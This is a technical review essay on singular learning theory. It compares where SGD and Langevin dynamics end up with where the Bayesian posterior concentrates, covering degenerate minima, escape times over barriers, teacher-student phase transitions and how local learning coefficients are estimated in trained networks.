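A commenter on the online post *My impression of singular learning theory* accepted that the posterior concentrates near singular points but saw no mechanism that would draw SGD to them. The commenter understood why SGD would be attracted to broad basins, but not why it would be attracted to "weird points where many broad basins intersect", such as the crossing at a = b = 0 in the model abx. The post's author relied on the stationary distribution of Langevin dynamics, which already favours such points, but SGD may never settle into that distribution. Carroll, who has written an introduction to the theory, answered "We don't know yet!" when asked whether SGD finds points of low λ as the posterior does.

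Later work has found several mechanisms that move parameters towards degenerate regions. They depend on the type of noise, and some of them stop the parameters short of the most degenerate point. One loss function is enough to compare them:

V = x₁⁴x₂²

V is zero on both axes. Near the x₁-axis (where x₂ = 0), V grows as the square of x₂, so λ = 1/2. Near the x₂-axis (where x₁ = 0), V grows as the fourth power of x₁, so λ = 1/4. The x₂-axis is therefore more degenerate.

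### Where SGD gets stuck

In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer and Mace (2024) trained models with one or two parameters and compared the end points of many SGD runs with the posterior for the same model. Each model multiplies a random input x by a polynomial p(w) in its parameters w. The labels are in effect random noise around zero, so the average loss is p(w)²/2 plus a constant.

The first one-dimensional loss had an ordinary quadratic minimum and a degenerate one, with a barrier between them. At a large enough learning rate, every SGD run that started in the quadratic well crossed to the degenerate one, and the fraction that had not yet crossed fell exponentially with time. The posterior also concentrates at the degenerate minimum.

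But they agreed for different reasons. When Corlouer and Mace moved the two minima further apart, the quadratic well became sharper and the barrier higher, yet the runs escaped more easily. In a sharp well, an unusual batch can move the parameters far up the side, where the gradient is so steep that the next step may carry them over the barrier. The learning rate and the sharpness of the well affected the escape rate much more than the batch size did.

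The second loss had two degenerate minima, one flatter (more degenerate) than the other. No run moved from the less flat minimum to the flatter one, with or without momentum. More runs ended at the flatter minimum, but only because its wider basin contained more of the starting points. The posterior, by contrast, moved completely to the flatter minimum as n grew.

In two dimensions, Corlouer and Mace removed the barrier, so that a line of minima led straight to a more degenerate point. When the loss was quadratic across the line, the runs zigzagged along it towards that point and slowed down as they approached. When the loss was flatter than quadratic, the runs stopped where they met the line, while the posterior concentrated more and more around the most degenerate point.

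The gradient explains the difference. On a zero-loss line p(w) = 0, and the gradient of a batch reduces to

−(average of x × label error) · ∇p(w).

For p = x₁²x₂, the average loss is V/2 and ∇p = (2x₁x₂, x₁²). On the x₁-axis this gradient is (0, x₁²), so label errors keep pushing the parameters off the axis. The slope of the loss then returns them to the axis a little closer to the crossing. SGD reached the crossing of abx in the same way in the previous section. On the x₂-axis ∇p is (0, 0), so every batch has zero gradient and the parameters don't move.

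Corlouer and Mace show that if a model is analytic in its parameters and linear in its input, the covariance of the batch noise near a critical point is proportional to the matrix of curvatures. To leading order, there is therefore no noise in directions where the loss has no curvature.

These models probably exaggerate how often SGD gets stuck. The gradients for all their training examples share the single factor ∇p, so they all vanish together. In a large network, different examples affect different parameters, so the gradients all vanish in the same direction only when the parameters are specially arranged. This happens, for instance, when all the weights into and out of a rectified linear unit are zero, because training on any example leaves those weights unchanged.

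### Langevin drift along the zero-loss set

Larsson answers the commenter's objection for Langevin noise. He asks how parameters that start on the zero-loss set move along it when the temperature T is very low.

Suppose they start on the x₁-axis. The noise carries them off the axis to about the distance at which V equals T, which is |x₂| = √T/x₁². At x₁ = 0.5 the valley is therefore four times as wide as at x₁ = 1. Random motion spends more time where there is more room, so the parameters drift towards the crossing even though the loss is zero all along the axis. If we choose the unit of time so that the noise adds a variance of 2 per unit, Larsson's calculation gives, for very small T,

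dx₁ = −(2/x₁) dt + √2 dW.

The factor 2 is the ratio of the two exponents in V. The pull 2/x₁ grows without limit near the crossing. On average, x₁² falls by 2 per unit of time, so parameters that start at x₁ = 1 take half a unit to reach the x₂-axis. With a learning rate of 0.005, batches of 20 and a per-example gradient variance of 1, that time is 800,000 steps.

Once the parameters reach the x₂-axis, they stay on it. The volume of the valley around the x₁-axis is proportional to 1/x₁² at each point, and the integral of 1/x₁² near zero is infinite, so in the limit the region around the x₂-axis contains all of the valley's volume. The parameters can still move along the x₂-axis. A weaker pull of 1/(2x₂) draws them towards the crossing, but they pass through it and continue along the axis. The process has moved from λ = 1/2 to λ = 1/4 without any change in the loss.

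For the loss a²b², the parameters drift to the crossing, where only the multiplicity is higher, and stop there.

Larsson extends this to every analytic loss by dividing the zero-loss set into strata of points with the same λ and multiplicity. Motion within a stratum can end only when the run leaves the region under study or reaches a more singular stratum. His results suggest that a run moves through increasingly singular strata until it reaches the most singular one connected to its starting point by a path of zero loss. The posterior, by contrast, favours the most singular stratum wherever it lies. This drift cannot carry a run between two phases separated by a barrier.

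Larsson proves that the mathematical forms that describe the motion within each stratum converge as the temperature falls. He does not prove that the process itself converges, or that the motions on different strata join into one process. He also assumes noise of equal strength in all directions and an analytic loss, which excludes networks of rectified linear units.

The limit can also be far from the behaviour at realistic temperatures. Let both parameters stay between −1 and 1, and take the strip around the x₂-axis in which x₁ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. It covers 10% of the square. In the long run, Langevin dynamics spends the following share of its time there:

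| 1/T | Share of time in the strip |
|---|---|
| 200 | 24% |
| 8,000 | 52% |
| 1,000,000 | 86% |

The second row corresponds to the learning rate and batch size above. At that temperature the x₂-axis attracts the parameters but does not trap them.

Larsson's theory also concerns the loss on a fixed dataset, which may lack the singularities of the population loss. If we fit abx to 1,000 examples whose labels have errors of variance 1, the best value of ab is typically about 0.03 away from zero. The best parameters then form a curve with no crossing, and λ is 1/2 everywhere on it, so there is no more singular point for the process to reach as T goes to zero. At T = 1/1,000, however, the loss at the old crossing, a = b = 0, is only about 0.0005 above the minimum, or half of T, so the process still moves much as if the crossing were there.

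### The time to leave a singular well

When a barrier separates two phases, the noise has to push the parameters over it. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculate how long this takes on average under Langevin dynamics, which was an open problem in the online agenda *Math for AI Safety*. For a well with learning coefficient λ and multiplicity m in a model with d parameters, they prove that at low temperature

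mean time ≈ C · exp(h/T) · T^(λ − d/2) · (log 1/T)^(m−1).

Here h is the height of the barrier. The constant C depends on the volume of the well and the curvature at the saddle, which is the lowest point on the barrier.

The formula divides a quantity by a flow, just as dividing a tank's volume by its outflow gives the average time water spends in it. If many copies of the network follow the long-run distribution, the weight of copies in the well is proportional to T^λ · (log 1/T)^(m−1), by the same volume law that gives the free energy formula. The flow of copies over the saddle is proportional to T^(d/2) · exp(−h/T). A more degenerate well holds more copies for the same flow over the saddle, so they take longer to escape on average.

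At T = 0.01, lowering λ by 2 multiplies the mean escape time by 0.01⁻², or 10,000, if the constants stay the same. Raising the barrier by 0.092 would have the same effect. At T = 0.000125, the temperature that matches a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 20, lowering λ by 2 multiplies the time by 64 million, as does raising the barrier by 0.0022. The learning coefficient therefore has a large effect on relative escape times when wells have almost equal barriers, but small differences in barrier height can outweigh it.

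Wang and Zhu work out one example with two parameters. The starting well is a circle of minima whose curvature vanishes at one point, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The barrier is about 0.74 high, so at T = 0.01 it multiplies the escape time by about e⁷⁴, while the factors that come from the singularity multiply it by about 46.

The formula does not include the λ of the destination. Under Langevin dynamics, a degenerate well gains its large share of the posterior because parameters take longer to leave it, not because they find it sooner. Transitions in the toy model of superposition usually go from low λ to high λ, so they start in the kind of well that parameters are slowest to leave.

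But the theorem does not cover that model. It requires two wells with equal loss, whereas the observed transitions lowered the loss. It also requires a single simple saddle, where the loss curves downward in one direction and upward in all the others. In the toy model, turning all the arrows together never changes the loss, so every saddle between polygons has at least one flat direction. Wang and Zhu also assume a periodic parameter space and constant noise, and they calculate a mean, which does not give the probability of a transition within a fixed number of steps.

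*Almost Bayesian* contains a related result for a neighbourhood without a barrier. If diffusion is equally fast in all degenerate directions, the time to pass through the neighbourhood is proportional to ε^λ, where ε is the tolerated loss. Since ε is small, a lower λ again means a slower passage. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that their large-scale formula seems to give the opposite result. They reconcile the two by arguing that diffusion can fill only a limited part of a region with low λ.

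### Do free energy differences predict when a network changes phase?

Lakkapragada proposed that the time to a transition depends exponentially on the change in free energy. He tested this rule on grokking and on the toy model of superposition, and the test on the toy model gave no clear result.

He trained 500 networks to add two numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs as training data, and 168 of them (34%) grokked before training ended. For each of these 168, he estimated λ before and after the change, calculated the difference in free energy and compared it with the logarithm of the time the change took. The fitted line sloped downwards, which he counts as consistent with the rule, but the differences in free energy explained little of the variation in time.

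The slope is hard to interpret. The paper defines the difference as the earlier free energy minus the later one, which is positive when free energy falls, but it also states that the difference is negative. If the plot follows the definition, larger drops in free energy were associated with shorter waits. If it uses the opposite sign, they were associated with longer waits, which matches Lakkapragada's written description of his hypothesis. The analysis also leaves out the 332 networks that had not grokked when training ended. Any that would have grokked later would have had the longest waits, so excluding them could change the slope.

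Wang and Zhu's result is a reason to expect a weak fit even with perfect measurements. At T = 0.01, raising a barrier from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the waiting time by about 22,000 without changing the free energy on either side of it. A better test would need to estimate the barrier, and probably the noise too.

### Batch noise on a curve of minima

The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) concludes from the properties of SGD noise that training is generally not a simple relaxation to thermal equilibrium. The results of Larsson and of Wang and Zhu therefore need a counterpart for noise that changes with position.

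Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, analyze SGD near smooth sets of minima when the learning rate η is very small. SGD follows gradient descent until it reaches such a valley, then moves on two time scales. Across the valley, the parameters fluctuate and settle into a steady pattern within about 1/η steps. Along the valley, they drift at a speed proportional to η², so they take about 1/η² steps to move a noticeable distance. For η = 0.005, that is 40,000 steps, up to constant factors. Jumping to another basin would take a number of steps that grows like exp(1/η), which is e²⁰⁰ for the same η.

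The drift occurs because the valley's walls are steeper in some places than in others. When noise pushes the parameters to either side, gradient descent moves them mostly back towards the valley floor, but also slightly towards where the walls are less steep. The sideways pushes cancel on average, while the small movements along the valley add up because they are always in the same direction. Li and colleagues show that when the noise comes from label errors, this drift steadily lowers the total curvature of the loss.

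On the x₁-axis of V, this drift has the same direction as Larsson's, but it slows as x₁ falls, while Larsson's speeds up. Take the model p = x₁²x₂ with label errors of variance 1. Near the axis, the curvature is x₁⁴ and the batch noise has variance x₁⁴/B, so both shrink in proportion as x₁ falls. The spread of x₂ therefore stays the same, whereas with Langevin noise it would grow as the valley widens. The average change in x₁ per step is −(η²/B)x₁³. The table compares the two kinds of noise for a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 20.

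| | Langevin noise | Batch noise from label errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pull towards the crossing | grows as 1/x₁ | shrinks as x₁³ |
| Time from x₁ = 1 | 800,000 steps on average to reach the x₂-axis | 1.2 million steps to x₁ = 0.5, 40 million to x₁ = 0.1 |
| On the x₂-axis | keeps moving along it | stops |

The mechanism the commenter said was missing therefore exists for both kinds of noise, but with label errors it can be too slow to matter in a normal training run.

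The framework of Li and colleagues also does not cover the singular points themselves, because they assume that the number of curved directions is the same everywhere on the set of minima. At the crossing of V this number drops from one to zero, so their theorem can describe how training approaches the crossing but not what happens when it gets there.

Every zero-loss point of V gives the same function, but in other models drift along a zero-loss set can change what a network does on new inputs. Li and colleagues prove this for an overparametrised linear model with d inputs, of which only κ matter. SGD with label noise needs a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, while gradient descent from a large initialisation needs a number proportional to d. For κ = 10 and d = 10,000, that is about 92 versus 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

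*Learning the identity* (2026) tests how the resting point depends on the noise. In one experiment, a two-layer linear network learns to reproduce its two-dimensional input, which many pairs of layers can do perfectly. The labels have noise of variance v in one coordinate and 2 − v in the other. The theory predicts that label noise will move SGD to a pair where the smallest singular value of the first layer is v^(1/4) and the largest of the second is v^(−1/4). For v = 0.01, these are 0.32 and 3.2. In ten runs per setting, the networks settled near the predictions, and were closer at the lower learning rate. When v was zero, the theory gave no resting point, and the first layer kept shrinking in one direction while the second kept growing.

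Changing v adds only a constant to the average squared error here, because the total noise variance stays at 2. The set of minima and its learning coefficients stay the same. SGD's resting point therefore depends on a property of the noise that the average loss does not contain, and we could not have predicted it from λ alone.

### Noise that traps

Batch noise can also pull parameters into a region where the noise vanishes. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, explain this with a quantity that changes by a random percentage at each step. Suppose each step multiplies the distance to that region by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average distance stays the same, but one rise and one fall multiply the distance by 0.75, so after 100 steps the typical distance is less than a millionth of its starting value.

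SGD noise behaves like this near an invariant set, a set of parameters that SGD cannot leave once it is inside. Chen, Kunin and colleagues identify two kinds that are common in neural networks. In one, all the weights into and out of a hidden unit are zero. In the other, two units in the same layer have identical weights. On either set, the network computes the same function as a smaller network.

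For a single parameter θ with an invariant set at θ = 0, they prove that the set attracts SGD, in the continuous-time approximation, if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0.

L″(0) is the curvature of the loss there. D is half the variance of the gradient for one example, multiplied by the learning rate and divided by the batch size. D″(0) measures how fast this noise grows with distance from the set.

Noise can make SGD approach the x₂-axis of V much faster. The curvature across the axis is zero, so any noise that grows with distance from the axis makes it attractive. With label errors as before, a learning rate of 0.005, batches of 20 and x₂ held at 1, x₁ typically falls from 0.1 to 0.001 in about 1.1 million steps, compared with 50 million without noise. SGD therefore collapses onto the more degenerate axis, but stops moving along the axis once there.

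The same condition can hold where the curvature is negative, so noise can attract SGD to a saddle or even a local maximum of the training loss. Suppose the curvature is −0.01 and the standard deviation of the gradient for one example is 3|θ|. With batches of 20, the parameters leave the saddle at a learning rate of 0.005, but at 0.05 the noise holds them there. In such a case, a higher learning rate would prolong a plateau instead of ending it. The posterior has no counterpart, because as n grows it gives less and less weight to any point with lower loss nearby.

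Chen, Kunin and colleagues report that units in trained deep networks vanish or become identical. However, noise alone traps parameters less easily when it acts in several directions. If the noise has equal strength in k directions and grows in proportion to the distance from the degenerate region, the typical distance shrinks only for k = 1 and grows for k above 2. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) derives a condition of this kind and concludes that, with more directions, weight decay or the slope of the loss must trap the parameters.

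SGD may approach a singular point without reaching it. *Dead Directions* (2026) measured this in a network whose effective weights are u² − v², trained on a target that needs only one of them. For each unneeded weight, the singular point is u = v = 0. In 45 measurements with SGD or very similar updates, no unneeded weight reached that point exactly, and the paper reports that gradient noise kept them hovering around it. With updates close to those of Adam, 7% to 9% of the unneeded weights reached it. The choice of optimizer can therefore affect whether a run ends at a singular point or only near one.

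*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) tracks the noise in SGD as these networks go through a sequence of transitions, learning the components of their task one at a time, strongest first. The noise along each component peaks before the network has fully learned that component and then fades, reaching zero if the labels contain no errors. A model with this changing noise matches SGD better than Langevin dynamics does, both during learning and at the end of training. The noise mainly affects how long each transition takes and does not change their order.

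## When does the posterior change phase while gradient training stays behind?

As in the two-well example, a posterior changes phase by reweighting parameter settings, so a barrier between two regions does not slow it down. A training run has to cross the barrier, and can therefore stay in a phase that has lost almost all of its posterior probability. In the toy model of superposition, for example, no run moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon.

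The mismatch can grow with the size of the network. In many large models, the free energy difference between two phases and the barrier separating them are both proportional to the input dimension d. Suppose each is 0.05d. At d = 200, the old phase holds about 0.005% of the posterior, but noise takes about 22,000 times as long to carry a training run out of it as it would without the barrier. At d = 400, the old phase holds about two billionths of the posterior, and the factor is about 485 million. So the larger network has a sharper posterior transition and a longer delay in training. The barrier is one of free energy, so it can be a region of high loss or a passage so narrow that random movement rarely finds it.

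### The committee machine

Physicists study this gap in teacher-student models. A teacher network with random weights labels random inputs, and a student network with the same architecture has to recover the teacher's function from the labelled examples. The student's prior is the distribution that the teacher's weights were drawn from, which makes it possible to calculate the posterior in the limit of large dimension.

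*The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) analyses a network whose K hidden units each vote +1 or −1, with the majority deciding the output. When examples are scarce, the posterior estimate is the same for every hidden unit of the student. Above a critical sample size, the units specialise, each aligning with a different hidden unit of the teacher. Networks with linear units have no such transition.

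Aubin and colleagues compare the posterior with approximate message passing (AMP), an algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimate of each weight and of that weight's uncertainty. AMP runs in polynomial time, and theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm does better on these problems. The table gives the number of examples at which each transition occurs.

| Hidden units and weights | Posterior | AMP |
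|---|---|---|
| 2 units, Gaussian weights | specialises at 2.04d | specialises at 2.04d |
| 2 units, weights of ±1 | recovers the teacher at 1.54d | specialises at 1.58d, recovers the teacher at 1.99d |
| Many units (K), Gaussian weights | specialises at 7.65Kd | needs at least the order of K²d |

In the first row the transition is continuous, and AMP follows the posterior through it. In the other two rows the posterior jumps to a separate solution, and AMP needs more examples than the posterior to reach it. With d = 10,000 and weights of ±1, the posterior identifies the teacher once there are 15,400 examples, but AMP needs 19,900.

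The gap is much wider with many hidden units. A specialised solution first appears at 7.17 examples per weight and dominates the posterior from 7.65. But AMP settles on the unspecialised solution, because that solution remains stable and AMP starts with no information to distinguish one hidden unit from another. With 100 hidden units and d = 10,000, the posterior specialises at 7.65 million examples, while AMP needs on the order of 100 million. At 50 examples per weight, the posterior's error is about 0.025 and AMP's is still 0.28, where guessing would give 0.5.

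Aubin and colleagues did not run gradient descent, so these thresholds do not measure its performance. They point out that noisy gradient methods generalised no better than AMP in earlier models of this kind. A similar gap is therefore likely for gradient descent, but this is an inference. We can infer even less about SGD from the case with weights of ±1, because SGD cannot take small steps between two allowed values.

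The thresholds also come from a different limit than Watanabe's. His theorem fixes the network and lets n go to infinity, but here d and n grow together, with a fixed number of examples per dimension. The free energies of both phases are then proportional to d, and the expansion in λ log n does not apply. For any fixed d and K, a large enough n also exceeds K²d. The gap therefore lies at intermediate sample sizes, which Watanabe's limit does not cover.

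### Wider and deeper networks

Two papers from 2025 test the optimiser Adam, which brings the comparison closer to ordinary training. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) study a network with one hidden layer whose width is proportional to the input dimension d, trained on a number of examples proportional to d². Their experiments used d = 150 and 75 hidden units.

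The posterior again has an unspecialised phase and a specialised one. In the unspecialised phase, the student learns the best approximation to the teacher that uses only linear and quadratic terms, and the teacher's higher-order terms act like noise in the labels. The student can use the higher-order terms only by aligning its hidden units with the teacher's. Tanh has no quadratic term, so with tanh units the error stays constant as the amount of data increases and then drops suddenly at the transition.

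Barbier and colleagues sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. With rectified linear units and equal output weights, chains that started at the teacher's weights stayed specialised. Chains that started at random stayed unspecialised, even at sample sizes where the specialised phase dominates the posterior. This sampler would reach the exact posterior if it ran long enough, so the delay cannot come from batch noise having the wrong shape.

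After Barbier and colleagues halved Adam's error, it was close to the theory's prediction for the unspecialised phase. They halved it because the prediction is for an average over many posterior samples, while Adam produces a single network. In this setting the teacher is statistically equivalent to one more draw from the posterior, so a single sample has twice the squared error of the average. Adam therefore performed roughly like a random draw from the unspecialised phase, which the posterior had already left, even though Barbier and colleagues favoured it by recording the lowest test error of each run.

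*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to any number of layers and tests whether algorithms can reach the specialised phase in networks with one or two hidden layers. Layers nearer the input specialise with less data than later ones. Within a layer, hidden units with large output weights specialise first. In one tanh network with output weights of two sizes, the units with the smaller weights specialise at about 5d² examples, or ten per hidden-layer weight.

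They also followed individual Monte Carlo runs from random starting points, using 3d² examples in one experiment and 2.5d² in another. The error quickly fell to the value predicted for the unspecialised phase, stayed there, and then slowly approached the value for the specialised phase. The length of this plateau grew exponentially with d. Adam also took exponentially long when the output weights had only a few distinct values.

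These runs support part of the Bayesian account. Although the dataset was fixed, each run first plateaued in the phase that dominates the posterior for smaller datasets, at the error the theory predicted. The posterior predicted the order of the phases but not the length of the plateau, and Barbier and colleagues make no theoretical claims about how learning proceeds during training. They also found that Adam behaves differently depending on whether the student learns the output weights or receives them from the teacher, a choice that does not affect the posterior at leading order.

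The delay is less clear when the output weights vary continuously. With Gaussian output weights and plenty of data, half of Adam's error fell below the value for the unspecialised phase, and the tests for exponential slowing were inconclusive. With these weights, the posterior goes through a long series of small transitions, starting with the units that most affect the output, instead of one collective jump. Unequal output weights also shrink the range of sample sizes over which the old and new phases coexist.

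*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen, 2026) finds only a small gap in a related case. The strengths of the teacher's hidden units fall off as a power law with exponent β, so the number of units the student can learn grows steadily with n. While units remain to be learned, the best possible error is proportional to n^(1/(2β) − 1). For β = 1, a hundred times as much data reduces the error tenfold. Once the student has learned all the units, the same increase reduces it a hundredfold.

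A student trained with Adam followed these laws closely when its width was near the number of learnable units. But matching a scaling law is a weak test of when each transition happens. If Adam needed twice as much data to learn every unit, the exponent would stay the same and, for β = 1, the error would be only about 1.4 times as large.

### Copying in attention

The calculation in *Phase Transitions in Attention* concerns an attention head found in real language models, which copies information from the previous token. In the main experiments, each input is a sequence of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of five, and the network must output the preceding token at every position. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the sequence learns only how often each token occurs. To solve the task, the head has to concentrate on one position.

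With standard softmax attention, the attention weights at each position add up to one. To put 90% of the attention on one of 25 tokens, that token's score must exceed the others by about 5.4, and for 100 tokens by about 6.8. The prior penalises the square of this difference, which grows roughly as (log L)² for sequences of length L. The benefit from the data is proportional to the number of training sequences divided by L. The benefit therefore equals the penalty at a critical number of sequences proportional to L · (log L)², which increases about eightfold when L goes from 25 to 100.

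The theory predicts a jump from even attention to copying at about 300 sequences. Networks trained with Adam, ten at each of 14 dataset sizes, jumped at about the same point. Every softmax run reached the solution with the highest posterior probability, so training did not lag here, even though the transition is first-order. One possible reason is that each new run starts at random weights with a high loss, rather than in the old phase, and the path downhill from there may lead directly to the better solution.

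With linear attention, a simplified version without the softmax, the test losses of the Adam runs instead formed two clusters, because some runs had become stuck in a worse local minimum. The paper leaves those runs out of its comparison with the theory. It selects runs by loss alone, not by agreement with the predicted attention pattern, but the close match it reports applies only to the successful runs.

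The networks sampled with Langevin dynamics do not settle whether training can find a phase either, because each Langevin run started from the end point of an Adam run and so was already in a basin. These runs are a better test of the theory's description of a phase.

### Two limits that do not commute

*Phase Transitions in Attention* attributes the disagreement in the stuck runs to the order of two limits. Running Langevin dynamics for infinite time and then reducing the noise to zero gives a posterior concentrated on its best solution. Gradient descent without noise takes the limits in the opposite order, with the noise set to zero before the long run begins. The two orders can give different answers if a run can get stuck in a local minimum.

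In the two-well example, the loss at the bottom of the right well is 0.01 lower than at the bottom of the left well, where training starts. Suppose the barrier rises 0.1 above the bottom of the left well and the widths of the wells can be ignored.

| Temperature | Factor favouring the right well in the long run | Factor by which the barrier lengthens the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
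| 0.001 | 22,000 | about 10⁴³ |

At any positive temperature, an infinitely long run visits both wells in proportion to their probabilities. If the temperature then goes to zero, all the probability ends up in the right-hand well, whereas a run that starts at zero temperature never leaves the left-hand one. Lowering the noise makes the right-hand well more probable in the long run, but the time needed to reach it grows much faster than the odds in its favor.

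In the teacher-student models, the dimension d adds a third limit. When the waiting time is exponential in d, taking d to infinity before the training time leaves the run trapped even at a positive temperature. Practical training has finite noise, a finite network and a finite number of steps, so which order of limits approximates it better depends on how the waiting time compares with the length of the run.

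### Training transitions without a posterior counterpart

The opposite mismatch would be a sudden change in training where the posterior changes smoothly or not at all. A small initialisation can produce something close to this. Suppose the function abx is trained to match 6x, with inputs of ±1 and a learning rate of 0.005. If training starts at a = b = 0.001, the gradient is tiny at first, so the loss stays near 18 before dropping quickly, and ab reaches half its final value after about 260 steps. Starting at a = b = 0.000001 increases this to about 500 steps, while starting at a = b = 1 reduces it to about 27 and removes most of the plateau.

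Under a standard Gaussian prior, a single example moves nearly all the posterior away from the origin, and the posterior does not depend on the starting weights. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis holds for this transition only in the sense that the posterior shifts between zero examples and one. The posterior has no stage that corresponds to a plateau of 260 or 500 steps.

In linear attention, one change that looks like a phase transition is not one in the posterior. As the training set grows, the network first begins to attend evenly to the whole sequence, and later shifts to copying. The first change is a continuous phase transition, predicted by the theory at about 23 sequences but reported near 100 in the account of the experiments. The second, at around 320 sequences, also separates two plateaus in the loss and comes with large fluctuations. But the copying component is already present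 after the first transition, because the even component makes it nonzero, and it grows smoothly from there. *Phase Transitions in Attention* calls this second change a crossover. It appears as the size of the dataset varies, so it does not show a sudden change within one training run.

Training can also be ahead of the posterior, as in the toy model's step from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon. In the teacher-student models, Monte Carlo chains that start at the teacher's weights stay specialised at some sample sizes where the posterior still favours the unspecialised phase. Starting there requires knowing the teacher's weights in advance, so this is little evidence about ordinary training. There seems to be no published case in which researchers followed a sudden training transition and ruled out a posterior transition between the same two phases at every sample size.

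### How common is each mismatch?

Nobody has surveyed either mismatch across a wide range of tasks, and the evidence comes from a handful of small models. Training lags most clearly behind first-order transitions in which many equally strong hidden units have to specialise together. The lag is smaller or uncertain when the units vary widely in strength, and it did not appear in any run with softmax attention. A first-order transition in the posterior therefore suggests a delay but does not guarantee one. The opposite mismatch is harder to find, and most known examples are partial, but few experiments have looked for it.

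Tests of Bayesian theories also tend to hide delays. In *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) predict a posterior transition in recurrent networks as the learning signal strengthens. They compare their theory with networks trained by Langevin dynamics, which they call a naive approximation of SGD. Agreement supports their calculation of the posterior, but it cannot show how often SGD would miss the transition.

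## What do learning-coefficient measurements show in transformers and in grokking?

Chen and colleagues could list the phases of their 18-parameter network and sample its posterior, but neither is practical for a transformer with millions of parameters. Researchers instead estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) at many checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. The resulting curves often turn at about the time the network learns something new. Interpreting a turn requires knowing how the estimate works and where it goes wrong.

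### From a checkpoint to an estimate

Lau and colleagues designed the standard estimator, which Chen and colleagues also used in the toy model. It starts from a checkpoint w* and a dataset of n examples, and it has four steps:

1. Replace the full posterior with a local one, whose density is proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²). The second term acts like a spring that pulls w back towards the checkpoint, and γ is the stiffness of the spring. The inverse temperature β is 1/log n.
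2. Sample from this density with Welling and Teh's method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step adds the pull of the spring and Gaussian noise to a step down the batch gradient.
3. Discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at the checkpoint and multiply by nβ.

The last step works because, by the volume law, the total weight of the local posterior around a minimum shrinks as (nβ)^(−λ), apart from logarithmic factors. The average excess loss is the rate at which the negative logarithm of that weight grows with nβ, which is λ/(nβ). For the loss x², the average excess is 1/(2nβ), and for x⁴ it is 1/(4nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives the correct λ values of 1/2 and 1/4. With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086, so around a minimum with λ = 100, the sampler's average loss is about 0.09 above the loss at the minimum.

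The choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe. At that temperature, the average of nL equals nL(w*) + λ log n to leading order, which matches the leading terms of the free energy. A sampler can therefore estimate λ from an average loss without computing the free energy integral.

### When the checkpoint is not at a minimum

A checkpoint from the middle of training is rarely at the local minimum that the definition of the LLC requires. If the loss slopes downwards at w*, the sampler slides downhill until the spring stops it. The average loss nearby can then be lower than the loss at the checkpoint, and the estimate becomes negative. For a loss that is a straight slope with a gradient of length g, Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates that the estimate is

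−(nβ)² g²/γ.

With nβ = 1,000, g = 0.1 and γ = 100, this gives −100, although the loss has no curvature at all.

Cai trained five three-layer networks to classify MNIST handwritten digits. After one pass through the data, the standard estimate of the learning coefficient averaged −3,161. It became positive only after the eighth pass, and reached 253 after 40 passes and 373 after 100. Much of such a curve reflects the slope of the loss flattening during training.

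A stiffer spring reduces the effect of the slope but also hides flat directions. At a minimum where one direction has curvature k, that direction adds

½ · nβk/(nβk + γ)

to the estimate. With the same nβ and γ as above, a curvature of 1 counts for 0.45 and a curvature of 0.01 for only 0.05. The true LLC counts both as 1/2. The estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions steeper than about γ/(nβ), and it can rise because existing directions become steeper while the true λ stays the same. If every direction is much flatter than that threshold, the estimate is simply proportional to the total curvature.

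The choice of reference loss in the last step can also determine whether the estimate rises or falls late in training. Cai compared three choices on the same sampled paths. Between the 40th and the 100th pass, the estimate rose from 253 to 373 when measured from the loss at the checkpoint. It fell from 117 to 91 when measured from the lowest loss on the path, and from 503 to 91 when measured from the lowest loss found around the final checkpoint.

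### How accurate is the sampling?

Testing the samplers requires networks whose LLC is known. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) used deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Aoyagi had derived an exact formula for their LLC in 2024. For two layers of 100 × 100 weights that learn a matrix of rank 10, the formula gives an LLC of 3,987.5, compared with 10,000 for a regular model with the same 20,000 parameters.

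They tested five samplers on networks of four sizes, up to about 100 million parameters. Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs broke down numerically at those step sizes. Two variants that scale the step for each parameter by the size of its recent gradients were accurate over a wider range. They also ranked networks by LLC more reliably, which matters because most studies of training rely on comparisons between estimates. One of the two, which borrows its scaling from the optimiser RMSProp, also makes it easy to tell when the step size is too large, because its estimates then exceed the theoretical maximum by orders of magnitude.

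No theorem explains why this sampling works. Existing convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. A deep linear network with M layers has a loss of degree 2M in its parameters, so its gradient grows faster than that when M is two or more. In the benchmark, every sampler started at an exact solution, so the benchmark supports estimates at the end of a successful run more than estimates in the middle of one.

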